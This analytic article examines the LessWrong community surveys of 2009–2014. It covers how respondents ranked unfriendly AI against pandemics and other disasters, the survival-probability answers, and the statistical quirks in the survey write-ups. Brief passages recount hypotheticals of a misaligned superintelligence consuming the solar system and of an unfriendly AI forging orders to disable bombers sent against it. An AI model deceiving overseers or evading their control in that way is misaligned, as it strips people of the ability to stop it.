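# Unfriendly AI in the LessWrong community surveys, 2009–2014

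## The surveys and the two questions they asked

LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence (AI). Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, founded it in 2009. Its readers filled in five community surveys between 2009 and 2014, which covered topics including religion, politics, philosophy and diet. Two questions were about global disaster. In the first-choice question, respondents named the disaster they thought most likely to kill more than 90% of humanity before 2100. In the survival question, they gave the probability that humanity would reach 2100 without a catastrophe on that scale.

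In the published tallies for at least three of the five surveys (2011, 2012 and 2014), more respondents chose a bioengineered pandemic from the first list than any other danger. Unfriendly AI, the danger at the centre of Yudkowsky's own work, came second or third. The margin was sometimes small, as in 2011, when it was 194 votes to 180.

### LessWrong and unfriendly AI

The forum grew out of Overcoming Bias, a blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson posted. On that blog, Yudkowsky wrote most of the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning and AI that became the core reading of the LessWrong community. He had also co-founded the Singularity Institute, a research charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI and was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In the 2012 survey, at least three-quarters of the 961 people who answered a question on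 donations to the Institute and its sister organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality, put zero. But Alexander, who wrote the surveys, used Yudkowsky's vocabulary in them.

"Unfriendly AI" means a highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human survival or welfare. The term does not imply malice. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the same danger "badly programmed superintelligence", in which people build a machine far cleverer than themselves and mistakenly give it a goal that leads it to wipe them out. In his example, a machine told to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who wanted the answer. The Singularity Institute hoped to make possible a "friendly AI" with superhuman abilities and goals that are good for people.

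### How the surveys worked

Scott Alexander, who posted on LessWrong as Yvain and later wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, ran the surveys. He usually announced each survey in a post with a link to an online form, left the form open for a few weeks (33 days in 2011, 23 in 2012), analyzed the answers with a statistics program and published the results in a second post, along with the data from respondents who had not asked for privacy.

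The respondents were people who saw the link and chose to answer, not a sample drawn from the readership. They did not need an account on the site, and in 2011 Alexander forgot to ask whether they had one, for which he apologised in *2011 Survey Results* (2011). In the comments under that year's announcement, *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey* (2011), one reader promised an upvote, a point of credit on the site, to everybody who took the survey and said so in a comment. Several people who had until then only read the site opened accounts and reported that they had taken it.

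| Survey | Results reported | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | May 2009 | 166 |
| 2011 | December 2011 | 1,090 |
| 2012 | December 2012 | 1,195 |
| 2013 | January 2014 | 1,636 |
| 2014 | January 2015 | 1,503 |

There was no survey in 2010. Adding up the last column would overstate the number of people who responded, because many took more than one survey; in 2012, 458 respondents said they had taken an earlier one. Alexander was reluctant to change a question once he had used it because he wanted to compare one year with the next, which also helps readers compare the five surveys.

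### The first-choice question

"Which disaster do you think is most likely," Alexander asked in 2011 and 2012, "to wipe out greater than 90% of humanity before the year 2100?" Respondents could pick one of these:

- pandemic (bioengineered)
- pandemic (natural)
- unfriendly AI
- nuclear war
- environmental collapse
- economic or political collapse
- nanotech (in the worst case, microscopic machines that copy themselves and eat up the biosphere)
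- asteroid

The wording of the 2009 version is less certain. Alexander's write-up that year, *Survey Results*, leaves out a few questions he could not work out how to analyse, and it gives neither the wording nor a tally for this one. We know he asked something similar because a reader commented on a respondent who had named an asteroid strike as the most severe risk.

The list may also have changed while the 2011 survey was open. One reader complained under the announcement that there was no option for societal collapse, but economic or political collapse received 134 votes in the final tally. The reader may have overlooked the option, or Alexander may have added it after the first responses came in, as he did with some other changes that year. If he added it, the earliest respondents chose from a shorter list.

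Six of the eight options have a direct counterpart in Bostrom's 2002 list of ways intelligent life on Earth might suddenly go extinct. Bostrom ranked his list roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion rather than a firm claim. He put badly programmed superintelligence one place above a genetically engineered virus, while the LessWrong respondents ranked those two in the opposite order.

Alexander presented the 2011 tally as a ranking of the "most feared" of the "existential risks", but neither phrase quite fits the question he had asked. Bostrom had defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A plague that killed 95% of people would count in the survey, but not under Bostrom's definition if the survivors eventually rebuilt what they had lost. Conversely, Bostrom's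 definition covers an AI that left nearly everyone alive but permanently took all important decisions out of human hands. The survey question does not, so a respondent who expected that outcome had no reason to tick unfriendly AI.

The question asked which disaster respondents thought most likely, which may not be the one they feared most. Readers pointed this out when the 2011 results came out. Someone might think nuclear war twice as probable as an AI catastrophe and still consider the AI catastrophe far worse. Someone who expected advanced AI only after 2100 would be unlikely to choose it as the most likely disaster before then, however dangerous they thought it would be. Some readers also thought that a friendly AI was the best long-term protection against all the other disasters, which would give even a person who chose "pandemic" a reason to work on AI. The question is therefore a poor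 guide to how much respondents cared about AI.

### The survival question

The second question was about the probability that humanity reaches 2100 without a catastrophe that kills more than 90% of people. Respondents answered in percent, so a higher number is more optimistic. The median answer was 80% in 2009, 2011 and 2012.

Alexander's write-up of the 2014 survey lists the answers to this question under the heading "P Global Catastrophic Risk", but the figures are probabilities of avoiding a catastrophe. An entry of 80 means an 80% chance that no such catastrophe happens, so anyone who takes the heading literally will mistake a fairly optimistic group for one that expects a catastrophe. His 2012 label, "No catastrophic risk", is more accurate.

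Some respondents may have made the same mistake. In 2011 one of them suggested changing the label "p(xrisk)", where "xrisk" is short for existential risk, to "p(NOT xrisk)", out of worry that people in a hurry would not read the question properly. Someone who went by the label and meant an 80% chance of survival would have typed 20. Another reader thought that some people would enter .5 when they meant 50%, and Alexander admitted in the *2011 Survey Results* that he could not tell whether an entry like .01 meant 1% or 0.01%.

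Since most respondents thought survival likely, both slips would on balance have made the group look more pessimistic than it was, though it is hard to say by how much. The 2011 mean was 67.6%, well below the median of 80%. Slips of this sort would produce such a gap, but so would a minority of sincere pessimists. The median is the safer figure to use because a few extreme entries hardly move it.

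### Shares, survival and the missing probability

Three quantities are easy to confuse here, and only two of them can come out of the surveys.

A first-choice share is the percentage of respondents who picked a given disaster. In 2011, 180 of the 1,090 respondents picked unfriendly AI, a share of 16.5%. (The 1,090 include about a hundred people who picked none of the eight disasters.) This share is not the respondents' estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Subtracting an answer to the survival question from 100 gives the chance of a catastrophe from any cause. Neither question gives the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI in particular, which is probably what most people who look up these surveys today want.

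A respondent's two answers put only loose limits on the probability she assigned to an AI catastrophe. If she gave humanity an 80% chance of survival, she had 20 percentage points of risk to divide among the disasters. Suppose that the eight options cover every possibility and that at most one such disaster can happen before 2100. If she ticked unfriendly AI, it must have the largest share of the 20 points, which could be anything from 2.5 (20 ÷ 8) to all 20. If she ticked bioengineered pandemic, AI could have anything from nothing to just under 10. One person could therefore tick unfriendly AI while thinking it 3% likely, and another, just as pessimistic overall, could tick the pandemic while thinking an AI catastrophe 9% likely.

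One 2009 respondent chose the asteroid but gave humanity only a 70% chance of surviving the century, which perplexed a reader who commented on the answer. If the 2009 question had the later wording and the later eight options, that person must have put the chance of an asteroid catastrophe at 3.75% or more (30% ÷ 8). Bostrom cites an estimate that a body a kilometre or more across hits the Earth about once in half a million years, which gives a chance of roughly 0.02% for the years from 2009 to 2100. The answer would not be strange if Alexander had asked which risk was the most severe.

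Multiplying the two published figures for 2011 probably does not give the group's average probability of an AI catastrophe. The mean chance of catastrophe was 100 − 67.6 = 32.4%, and 16.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI, so the product is 5.3%. This would be the average if every respondent had assigned all of their risk of catastrophe to their first choice, and if those who chose AI had been exactly as pessimistic as everybody else. The first condition is implausible for almost anyone. The second looks doubtful because a reader who reanalysed the 2011 data, in a comment under the results, found that people with stronger ties to the community gave humanity lower odds of survival and were also more likely to choose unfriendly AI.

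Alexander did not publish the missing figure anywhere else in those years either. He reported eleven probabilities in 2009, eleven in 2011 and twelve in 2012. They include the existence of God, the existence of aliens, the chance that cryonics works (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and the chance that we live in a computer simulation. None is the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. The omissions from the 2009 write-up leave a small doubt about that year, but he is unlikely to have dropped a probability as too hard to analyse, since probabilities are easy to average.

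The closest he came was a question about the date of the Singularity, the hypothetical point at which machines overtake human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast. Respondents were to name the year that the Singularity was equally likely to come before or after, or leave the space blank if they did not expect one at all. The median answer in 2011 was 2080. That is some evidence about how many readers expected powerful AI within the period covered by the first-choice question, but a date does not show whether the respondent expected it to be friendly or unfriendly.

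The surveys could easily have asked for the missing number. In July 2008, the year before the first LessWrong survey, participants at a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford filled in an informal questionnaire with their best guess at the chance of each type of disaster before 2100. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) gives the median estimate for each type.

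## The first two surveys, 2009 and 2011

When Alexander published the results of his first survey in May 2009, LessWrong was at most five months old. The average respondent had been in the community for more than a year, so many of the 166 respondents must have come from Overcoming Bias. Alexander roughly estimated that they had read about half of that blog.

Most respondents thought humanity would probably survive the century. Alexander's *Survey Results* gives a mean probability of survival of 73.1% and a median of 80%. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24.6 points. One reader thought many respondents were far too confident, giving probabilities of 99% or more without good information, especially on the questions about aliens and existential risk.

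Other readers tried to make sense of the respondent who had chosen the asteroid but gave humanity only a 70% chance of survival. One suggested that this person might have added up many unlikely disasters to reach 30%. Another replied that most astronomers put the odds of a strike below one in 1,000, and asked what the other 299 disasters were. A third defended the 30% because a careful estimate leaves room for disasters nobody has thought of yet. That is a fair point about the survival question, but the eight first-choice options in the 2011 tally include none for unforeseen disasters, so a respondent who worried mainly about those had nothing suitable to pick.

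In 2009, respondents' median date for the Singularity was mid-2067. The mean was the year 9,899, which Alexander blamed on one person who had answered 100,000 AD. But if at least a hundred people gave a date, a single answer of 100,000 would have raised the mean by less than a thousand years. An answer of 1,000,000 among about 130 would give roughly the published mean, so he may have dropped a zero when he wrote up the results. In either case, only the median is usable.

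Of the 114 respondents who had an opinion on what kind of Singularity to expect, 85 sided with Yudkowsky and 29 with Hanson. The two men had argued about this on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought a single AI might quickly improve itself far beyond human level, while Hanson expected faster growth spread across a whole economy. A single unfriendly AI would be much more dangerous in Yudkowsky's scenario.

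### The missing ranking for 2009

Alexander did not report how many respondents chose unfriendly AI as the most likely disaster. He uploaded the answers as a spreadsheet and invited anyone interested in the questions he had left out to analyse them. A copy is still online with the data from the four later surveys, so the 2009 votes can be counted. The total would be slightly low because Alexander removed twelve people who wanted to stay private before he uploaded the data. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

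Unfriendly AI may have done better in 2009 than in 2011. Two reasons to guess so are the support for Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity and the median date, which was 13 years earlier than in 2011 and would give an AI catastrophe more time to happen before 2100. But a person can accept Yudkowsky's account of the Singularity and still think a plague or a nuclear war more likely this century. No published figure supports the claim that either unfriendly AI or a pandemic came first in 2009.

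### The 2011 tally

Alexander published the first-choice votes for the first time in 2011. The table gives each disaster's share of all respondents, as he reported it, and its share of the 985 people who picked one of the eight.

| Disaster | Votes | Share of all 1,090 | Share of the 985 who chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (bioengineered) | 194 | 17.8% | 19.7% |
| Unfriendly AI | 180 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
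| Nuclear war | 151 | 13.9% | 15.3% |
| Environmental collapse | 145 | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Economic or political collapse | 134 | 12.3% | 13.6% |
| Pandemic (natural) | 89 | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Asteroid | 46 | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| Nanotech | 46 | 4.2% | 4.7% |

The figure for environmental collapse differs from the 12.3% in *2011 Survey Results*. Since 145 of 1,090 is 13.3%, Alexander probably repeated the percentage of the next item on his list, economic or political collapse, where 12.3% is correct. The error does not change the order of the items.

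Respondents were very divided. No disaster received a fifth of the votes, and only 60 votes separated first place from fifth. The 14-vote gap between the bioengineered pandemic and unfriendly AI is small for a survey of this size.

Alexander added the two kinds of pandemic together and called pandemics "the overwhelming leader", with 283 votes, or 26% of respondents, 103 more than unfriendly AI. The sum is reasonable if the question is whether respondents saw pandemics or AI as the greater threat. But it also shows how much the ranking depends on how Alexander divided the list, which had two entries for pandemics and one for AI. With a single entry for pandemics, AI would have been a distant second, assuming that people who chose the natural pandemic would have chosen the combined entry.

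The results look different when the options are grouped in other ways. The three disasters from new technology (engineered germs, AI and nanotech) together received 420 votes. The older worries of war, environmental collapse and economic or political collapse received 430. Only 135 people chose a natural pandemic or an asteroid.

### How much had changed since 2009

Alexander noticed that most of the 2011 probabilities were within one or two points of the 2009 ones, although the number of respondents had grown more than sixfold. He took this as evidence that the results were "a direct line to prevailing rationalist opinion" rather than the views of one random group. "Rationalist" is the community's word for itself. Readers can check his comparison against the figures in his two write-ups.

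| Probability that... | Mean 2009 | Mean 2011 | Change | Median 2009 | Median 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics is true | 55.65 | 56.5 | +0.85 | 65 | 65 |
| there are aliens in the universe | 70.3 | 69.4 | −0.9 | 90 | 90 |
| there are aliens in our galaxy | 40.9 | 41.2 | +0.3 | 35 | 30 |
| something supernatural exists | 4.1 | 5.4 | +1.3 | 0 | 0 |
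| God exists | 4.2 | 5.6 | +1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a revealed religion is true | 3.8 | 3.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| a person frozen today will be revived | 22.3 | 21.1 | −1.2 | 10 | 10 |
| someone now alive will reach 1,000 | 29.2 | 23.6 | −5.6 | 20 | 10 |
| we live in a simulation | 16.9 | 19.0 | +2.1 | 5 | 5 |
| humans are causing global warming | 69.4 | 70.7 | +1.3 | 80 | 85 |
| humanity reaches 2100 without the catastrophe | 73.1 | 67.6 | −5.5 | 80 | 80 |

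Alexander was right about most of the list. Eight of the eleven means moved by less than two points, and a ninth moved by 2.1. The mean for the survival question, one of the two exceptions, fell by 5.5 points, so his remark is not evidence that respondents' view of global catastrophe stayed the same.

The fall is probably too large to be luck. If the 2011 answers were spread about as widely as those of 2009, the standard error of the difference between the two means is about 2 points, and 5.5 is more than two and a half times that. (This treats the respondents as random samples, which they were not.)

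Mistakes in filling in the form may explain the fall better. If Alexander averaged decimal entries such as .8 without converting them to percentages, about 80 of them would be enough to explain the whole fall. But decimals should also have lowered the other high averages, and those for aliens in the universe, global warming and many worlds hardly moved. A mistake specific to the survival question, such as misreading the label "p(xrisk)", would fit better, but roughly one respondent in eleven would have had to make it. That seems a lot, and the 2009 respondents may have made the same mistake. Some of the change was therefore probably real.

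The median estimate of humanity's chance of avoiding a catastrophe from any cause was 80% in both 2009 and 2011. In 2011, a quarter of respondents put the chance at 50% or lower, and another quarter put it at 90% or higher.

As for Alexander's "direct line", the similar averages of the two groups of volunteers are good evidence that the same sort of person took the survey both times, but much weaker evidence about readers who did not take it. Answers to the first-choice question can't be compared because there is no 2009 tally.

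### How seriously to take the survival answers

An exchange about cryonics suggests caution about the 2011 survival figures. One reader pointed out that a frozen person cannot be revived if civilisation has ended, so anyone who expects a catastrophe should also give cryonics lower odds. The reader who had reanalysed the 2011 data replied that respondents' answers about humanity's survival and about cryonic revival were uncorrelated.

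These respondents may not have thought about how one answer affected the other. A more charitable explanation is that many took the cryonics question to assume that civilisation survives. The wording apparently allowed that reading, since Alexander's list of changes for the next survey included clarifying the point. The answers to the survival question could still be sincere, but they do not seem to come from a single worked-out picture of the future.

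In 2009 Alexander found that people who thought aliens more likely also thought human survival more likely. He explained this with Hanson's idea of the Great Filter, an obstacle that stops nearly all life from spreading through the galaxy. If nobody else is out there, perhaps something killed them. In 2011 he reported that people who believed in high existential risk were more likely to believe in aliens, and added that he had found the same thing last time, though he had found the opposite. He may have misremembered, or he may have read the survival scores the wrong way round in one of the two years, since a high number meant a low risk. A reader offered an explanation for the 2011 result: if the Great Filter lies ahead of us, we would expect aliens to exist but not to have colonised other systems.

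### The Singularity date and the check for anchoring

The median date for the Singularity moved from 2067 in the 2009 survey to 2080 in the 2011 survey. Some readers suspected that the form had influenced the answers. In the first version of the 2011 survey, respondents read about disasters "before the year 2100" and then gave a year for the Singularity. People's estimates tend to drift towards a number they have just seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

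Alexander changed the order after the first 104 responses, so the remaining 986 people presumably gave their date before they saw the year 2100. He then compared the two groups with a t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain. He found no significant difference, and the slight trend was in the opposite direction from what anchoring would produce.

This is reassuring, but the test was not strong. The middle half of the 2011 answers ran from 2050 to 2150. An anchor at 2100 would make early dates later and late dates earlier, and these shifts could cancel out in the average. A few respondents also gave such distant years that Alexander called the mean useless, and he does not mention removing them before he ran the test. Comparing how tightly the two groups' answers clustered around 2100 would have been more informative. The first 104 people were also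 not a random selection. They saw the post soonest, so they were probably more devoted readers, who tended to expect an earlier Singularity.

The change of order may also have increased the vote for unfriendly AI. Nine out of ten respondents had to think about the Singularity before they reached the disaster questions, which could have put AI in their minds. Alexander did not report whether the first 104 voted differently, though the data he published might show it.

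Respondents interpreted the question about the date of the Singularity differently, although Alexander had told disbelievers to leave it blank. In the comments on the *2011 Less Wrong Census Survey*, one reader who thought a Singularity slightly less than 50% likely did not know how to answer, because a blank would suggest disbelief and no year would have even odds on either side. Another reader in the same position assumed it would happen and answered 2350. The median of 2080 therefore leaves out disbelievers and mixes dates that assume a Singularity will happen with dates that do not, so it does not mean that half of the respondents expected one by 2080. Alexander added clearer instructions for sceptics to his list for the next survey.

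### The argument over second place

Readers began to argue about the vote for unfriendly AI as soon as the results appeared. One thought it looked bad for the Singularity Institute that 38.5% of respondents had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences but only 16.5% had chosen unfriendly AI. This reader asked whether the issue was too hard for most people, the Institute had explained it badly, or the crowd was right.

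The comparison uses two separate percentages, which don't show how many heavy readers chose unfriendly AI, but the published numbers set an upper limit. 420 people said they had read at least three-quarters of Yudkowsky's Sequences, and 180 people chose unfriendly AI. Even if all 180 were among the 420, at least 240 of the heavy readers, or 57%, chose something else or nothing. So the critic was right that most of them did not name AI as the likeliest disaster. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the essays were meant to convince them of. Another reader pointed out that the Sequences present unfriendly AI as a serious risk, but not necessarily the worst one.

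A sharper reply to the critic was that if 83.5% had chosen unfriendly AI, people would probably have taken that as proof that LessWrong was succumbing to groupthink. This is a good reply because it shows that the critic had no prior standard for a healthy result. If a low vote shows bad communication and a high vote shows groupthink, no vote could have counted in the Institute's favour.

A third reader had expected people on LessWrong to overestimate the danger of AI, since concern about AI was part of the reason the site existed. The modest vote made that seem less likely, but did not rule it out. Underestimation still seemed very improbable, so the reader concluded that the respondents' view of AI should be trusted slightly less than they trusted it themselves. This is sensible, but working out how large the correction should be requires an outside opinion to compare with the survey.

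Most of the other replies discussed the difference between the likeliest disaster and the most "worrisome" one, the critic's word. One reader defined worry as probability multiplied by how bad the outcome would be. Another wanted to include whether anyone could do anything about it. On that view, an altruist has less reason to worry about a danger that is inevitable, or that competent and well-funded people are already working on, than about a smaller one with hardly any funding. The first reader answered that this was partly counted already, since a neglected danger is also more probable.

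The discussion then turned to whether a friendly AI could be the best defence against the other disasters if an unfriendly one was not a likely killer. One reader asked how both could be true. If AI is powerful enough to save everyone, how could unfriendly AI not be dangerous enough to kill everyone? Somebody replied with a hypothetical case. Suppose that

1. without advanced AI, other problems will kill everyone in 2100;
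2. an unfriendly AI, if it comes first, will kill everyone;
3. a friendly AI, if it comes first and before 2100, will save everyone;
4. a friendly AI is not much harder to build than an unfriendly one.

The person who gave the example argued that in such a world, unfriendly AI is not a major risk, yet building a friendly AI is the only way to survive. The reader who had asked the question accepted the answer. The argument depends mostly on the fourth assumption, which people at the Singularity Institute would have been least willing to grant, since they thought friendly AI was a hard problem. If an unfriendly AI is much easier to build, it will probably come first, and it becomes a major risk again.

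A more ordinary reason to choose the pandemic was that it might come sooner. One reader thought that a bioengineered plague might well be possible in the near future, whereas unfriendly AI depended on a breakthrough whose timing nobody could predict. The same reader still approved of the Institute's work, because work on a hard problem has to start early. Another argued that if a friendly AI would take fifty years to build and some of the other disasters might strike within ten or twenty, somebody had to work on those disasters directly or nobody would be left to build it. With seven billion people in the world, the reader added, some could work on AI and others on the nearer dangers.

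## The surveys of 2012, 2013 and 2014, and the five years side by side

In 2012 unfriendly AI came third with 160 votes, 20 fewer than in 2011, although 101 more people picked a disaster. Environmental collapse moved ahead of it, and the bioengineered pandemic gained 78 votes. The top six stayed in the same order in 2013. In 2014 unfriendly AI returned to second place, five votes ahead of nuclear war.

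The table gives the votes for all three years, with Alexander's percentages in brackets. He calculated them as shares of nearly everyone who took the survey, including people who picked none of the eight disasters.

| Disaster | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic (bioengineered) | 272 (23.0%) | 374 (22.8%) | 310 (20.6%) |
| Unfriendly AI | 160 (13.5%) | 233 (14.2%) | 244 (16.2%) |
| Environmental collapse | 171 (14.5%) | 251 (15.3%) | 218 (14.5%) |
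| Nuclear war | 155 (13.1%) | 210 (12.8%) | 239 (15.8%) |
| Economic or political collapse | 137 (11.6%) | 175 (10.7%) | 151 (10.0%) |
| Pandemic (natural) | 99 (8.4%) | 145 (8.8%) | 113 (7.5%) |
| Asteroid | 43 (3.6%) | 65 (3.9%) | 64 (4.3%) |
| Nanotech | 49 (4.1%) | 57 (3.5%) | 47 (3.1%) |
| Picked one of the eight | 1,086 | 1,510 | 1,386 |

The 2014 result was due as much to nuclear war as to AI. Nuclear war gained 29 votes that year, although 124 fewer people picked a disaster. Russia had annexed Crimea in the spring, which may have put war on people's minds. But the news does not explain everything, since the natural pandemic option lost votes during the largest Ebola epidemic on record.

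### What readers made of the results

In the 2012 survey, the two kinds of pandemic together received 371 votes, more than twice as many as environmental collapse, the next option. The tally surprised one reader, who wondered whether the community was discussing the wrong catastrophes. This worry assumes that people should discuss dangers in proportion to their likelihood, which readers had already given reasons to doubt in 2011.

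When the 2013 results came out, another reader asked those who had voted for unfriendly AI why nanotechnology or biotechnology was not a much greater risk. The reader argued that "unfriendly humans" could use more limited AI tools to solve the remaining problems in those two fields long before anyone builds a general AI.

Someone replied to defend voting for AI over nanotech. They argued that tiny machines that escaped by accident would probably run out of whatever they were designed to live on. A medical machine that fed on glucose and oxygen might kill the patient, but it would not spread further. A seriously dangerous one would have to be designed deliberately, and people could still fight it, because a radio warning travels faster than the machines and bombers could burn the affected area. An unfriendly AI would have anticipated the bombers and might already have forged orders to dismantle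 them for maintenance.

The reply is persuasive about accidents, but the question was about people who meant harm. The argument also doesn't apply well to germs, which find their raw material in every new host and can spread for days before anyone notices. It may explain why nanotech received only 57 votes that year, but it does little to explain why anyone chose AI over the engineered pandemic, which received 374.

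### How large the gaps are

Some of the gaps in these tallies are so small that a few different respondents would have reversed them. Comparing each gap with what chance would produce helps to identify them. If *n* people in total chose one of the two options being compared, and each was equally likely to choose either, the standard deviation of the gap between the two totals would be √*n* votes. Dividing the actual gap by √*n* gives a score. Chance alone would produce a score of 2 or more, in either direction, about one time in twenty.

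In 2011, for example, 374 people chose either the bioengineered pandemic or unfriendly AI, and the gap was 14 votes. The square root of 374 is about 19.3, so the score is 14 ÷ 19.3, or about 0.7. The next table gives the gaps in votes, with scores in brackets and a minus sign where AI was behind.

| Gap | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioengineered pandemic ahead of AI | 14 (0.7) | 112 (5.4) | 141 (5.7) | 66 (2.8) |
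| AI ahead of environmental collapse | 35 (1.9) | −11 (−0.6) | −18 (−0.8) | 26 (1.2) |
| AI ahead of nuclear war | 29 (1.6) | 5 (0.3) | 23 (1.1) | 5 (0.2) |

The pandemic's lead over AI could easily have been due to chance in 2011. It was far too large for that in 2012 and 2013, and chance was still an unlikely explanation in 2014.

AI's rank is much less certain. In none of the four years does its gap to environmental collapse or nuclear war reach a score of 2, so the difference between second place in 2014 and third place in 2012 means little by itself. Adding the four tallies together gives AI 817 votes, environmental collapse 785 and nuclear war 755, but AI's lead over environmental collapse still has a score of only 0.8. That score is too high, because many people voted in more than one year.

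The calculation assumes that the respondents were a random sample of some larger group, which they were not. A score of 5.4 for 2012 therefore means only that if the same sort of volunteers had answered again, they would almost certainly have put the pandemic ahead of AI again. It does not give the same certainty about the readership as a whole, because the calculation would not show whether AI voters were less likely to take the survey.

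### What the list of options does to the vote

The first-choice question works like an election in which each person has one vote and the option with the most votes wins. The result depends on which candidates stand, because two similar candidates divide their supporters and a third can then beat both with a minority of the votes.

Bioengineered pandemics came first in all four published tallies, even though Alexander listed two kinds of pandemic separately, which should have made it harder for either to win. If everyone who chose either kind had chosen a single combined entry, pandemics would have led AI by 211 votes in 2012, 286 in 2013 and 179 in 2014.

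That assumption may be a little too favourable to pandemics. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. Seeing two entries may have reminded some respondents of a danger that a single word would not have.

The pandemic's first place also depended on how Alexander divided up the other options. He listed nuclear war separately from economic or political collapse, although a war could easily follow from a collapse, or the other way round. Suppose he had offered one option for both and kept the two pandemics apart. If voters had carried over, "war or collapse" would have beaten the bioengineered pandemic every time:

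| Year | War or collapse | Bioengineered pandemic | Both pandemics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 285 | 194 | 283 |
| 2012 | 292 | 272 | 371 |
| 2013 | 385 | 374 | 519 |
| 2014 | 390 | 310 | 423 |

If each pair had been a single entry, pandemics would have come first in 2012, 2013 and 2014 and lost by two votes in 2011. Unfriendly AI would not have won under any of these groupings. It could have done worse if Alexander had split it too, for example into AI that escapes human control by accident and AI built as a weapon.

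The options also overlap in ways that no regrouping can fix. If hostile people used AI tools to design a plague, as the reader who questioned the AI vote feared, a respondent would presumably have to tick "pandemic (bioengineered)". An unfriendly AI that started a nuclear war could go under either heading. Two people with the same expectations could therefore vote differently, depending on whether they thought of what started the disaster or what killed people.

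When the eight options are grouped by origin, their shares are much steadier than the individual ranks. The three dangers from new technology (engineered pandemics, AI and nanotech) received 42.6% of the votes in 2011, 44.3% in 2012, 44.0% in 2013 and 43.4% in 2014. War, environmental collapse and economic or political collapse together stayed between 42% and 44%. In 2012 a smaller share of respondents named AI as the most likely killer, but the share naming an engineered pandemic rose by somewhat more, so respondents as a group were no less worried about new technology than before.

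A vote of this kind also leaves out second choices, so AI would have received no votes even if every respondent had ranked it second. The 2014 survey hints that support for work on AI went well beyond the AI vote. Alexander asked people to rate MIRI's mission from 1 to 5. The 1,412 who answered gave it an average of 3.9 and a median of 4, while only 244 people had named unfriendly AI as the most likely disaster. Respondents rated MIRI's effectiveness lower, at 3.2 on average.

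By 2014 respondents could evidently write in an answer that was not on the list, but the examples Alexander published were mostly jokes, such as ennui and the blogging site Tumblr. That year 117 people either wrote in an answer or left the question blank.

### The five surveys together

The number of people who skipped the question changed from year to year, so the fairest comparison between years leaves them out. The next table does this wherever it gives a share of those who chose an answer.

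| | 2009 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked one of the eight disasters | not published | 985 | 1,086 | 1,510 | 1,386 |
| Rank of unfriendly AI | not published | 2nd | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Votes for unfriendly AI | not published | 180 | 160 | 233 | 244 |
| AI's share as published | not published | 16.5% | 13.5% | 14.2% | 16.2% |
| AI's share of those who chose | not published | 18.3% | 14.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% |
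| Leading option | not published | bioengineered pandemic | bioengineered pandemic | bioengineered pandemic | bioengineered pandemic |
| Leader's share of those who chose | not published | 19.7% | 25.0% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| Both pandemics, votes | not published | 283 | 371 | 519 | 423 |
| Both pandemics, share of those who chose | not published | 28.7% | 34.2% | 34.4% | 30.5% |
| Survival question, mean | 73.1% | 67.6% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 72.1% |
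| Survival question, median | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Median date of the Singularity | 2067 | 2080 | not published | 2089 | 2090 |

AI's share fell by 3.5 points between 2011 and 2012 and recovered 2.9 points by 2014. Each change is about two standard errors, again on the doubtful assumption that the samples were random, so there may be something to explain, but not much. The figures do not show concern about AI growing steadily over the period, since AI had a slightly smaller share of the vote in 2014 than in 2011.

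Many people also took more than one of the five surveys. In 2013, 638 respondents said they had taken an earlier survey, and in 2014, 757 did, about half of the total. Some of the steadiness in the table therefore comes from the same people giving the same answers again.

With *2012 Survey Results*, Alexander released the individual answers of 1,067 people, after removing nine duplicates, one garbled entry and 117 people who had asked for privacy or had not answered the question about it. He also deleted the response times and put the rows in random order. He had sorted the 2011 file by age. Nobody can therefore use either file to check whether early respondents voted differently from late ones, or test the effect of the question order by comparing the first 104 people of 2011 with the rest.

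### Survival and the Singularity

The median answer to the survival question was 80% in all five surveys, partly because people like round numbers. When many respondents write exactly 80, opinion on either side can shift a fair amount without moving the median. The middle half of answers ran from 50% to 90% in 2011, from 55% to 90% in 2012 and 2014, and from 60% to 95% in 2013. At least a quarter of respondents in each of these four years put humanity's chances at 60% or lower.

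The 2011 mean now looks like an outlier, since the mean rose again in 2012 and then stayed between 71% and 73%. Either an unusually pessimistic group answered in 2011, or more people than usual filled in the form incorrectly.

A detail in the comments under *2011 Survey Results* supports the second explanation. The reader who reanalysed the data kept only the 822 people who had written percentages, out of 930 in the public file. The other 108 must have used decimals or skipped all the probability questions, so they may well have included the 80 or so people whose decimal entries would explain the whole dip.

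Other high averages also rose in 2012, as expected if fewer people answered in decimals. The mean for human-caused global warming rose from 70.7% to 79.1%, and the mean for aliens in the universe from 69.4% to 74.2%. But both means had been just as low in 2009, so decimals probably explain only part of the rise.

Alexander's 2013 write-up has the same misleading heading over the survival figures as the 2014 one, and this seems to have confused the people who did the analysis. They found it strange that respondents who believed in things like cryonics and very long lifespans seemed slightly less likely to believe in global catastrophic risk. The correlation was −0.11 for long lifespans and −0.10 for the idea that we live in a simulation. Since a high score meant survival, the believers were slightly *more* worried about a catastrophe. That fits Alexander's 2012 finding, which put catastrophic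 risk in the same cluster as these beliefs. The link is weak in either case, because a correlation of 0.1 accounts for about 1% of the variation in the answers.

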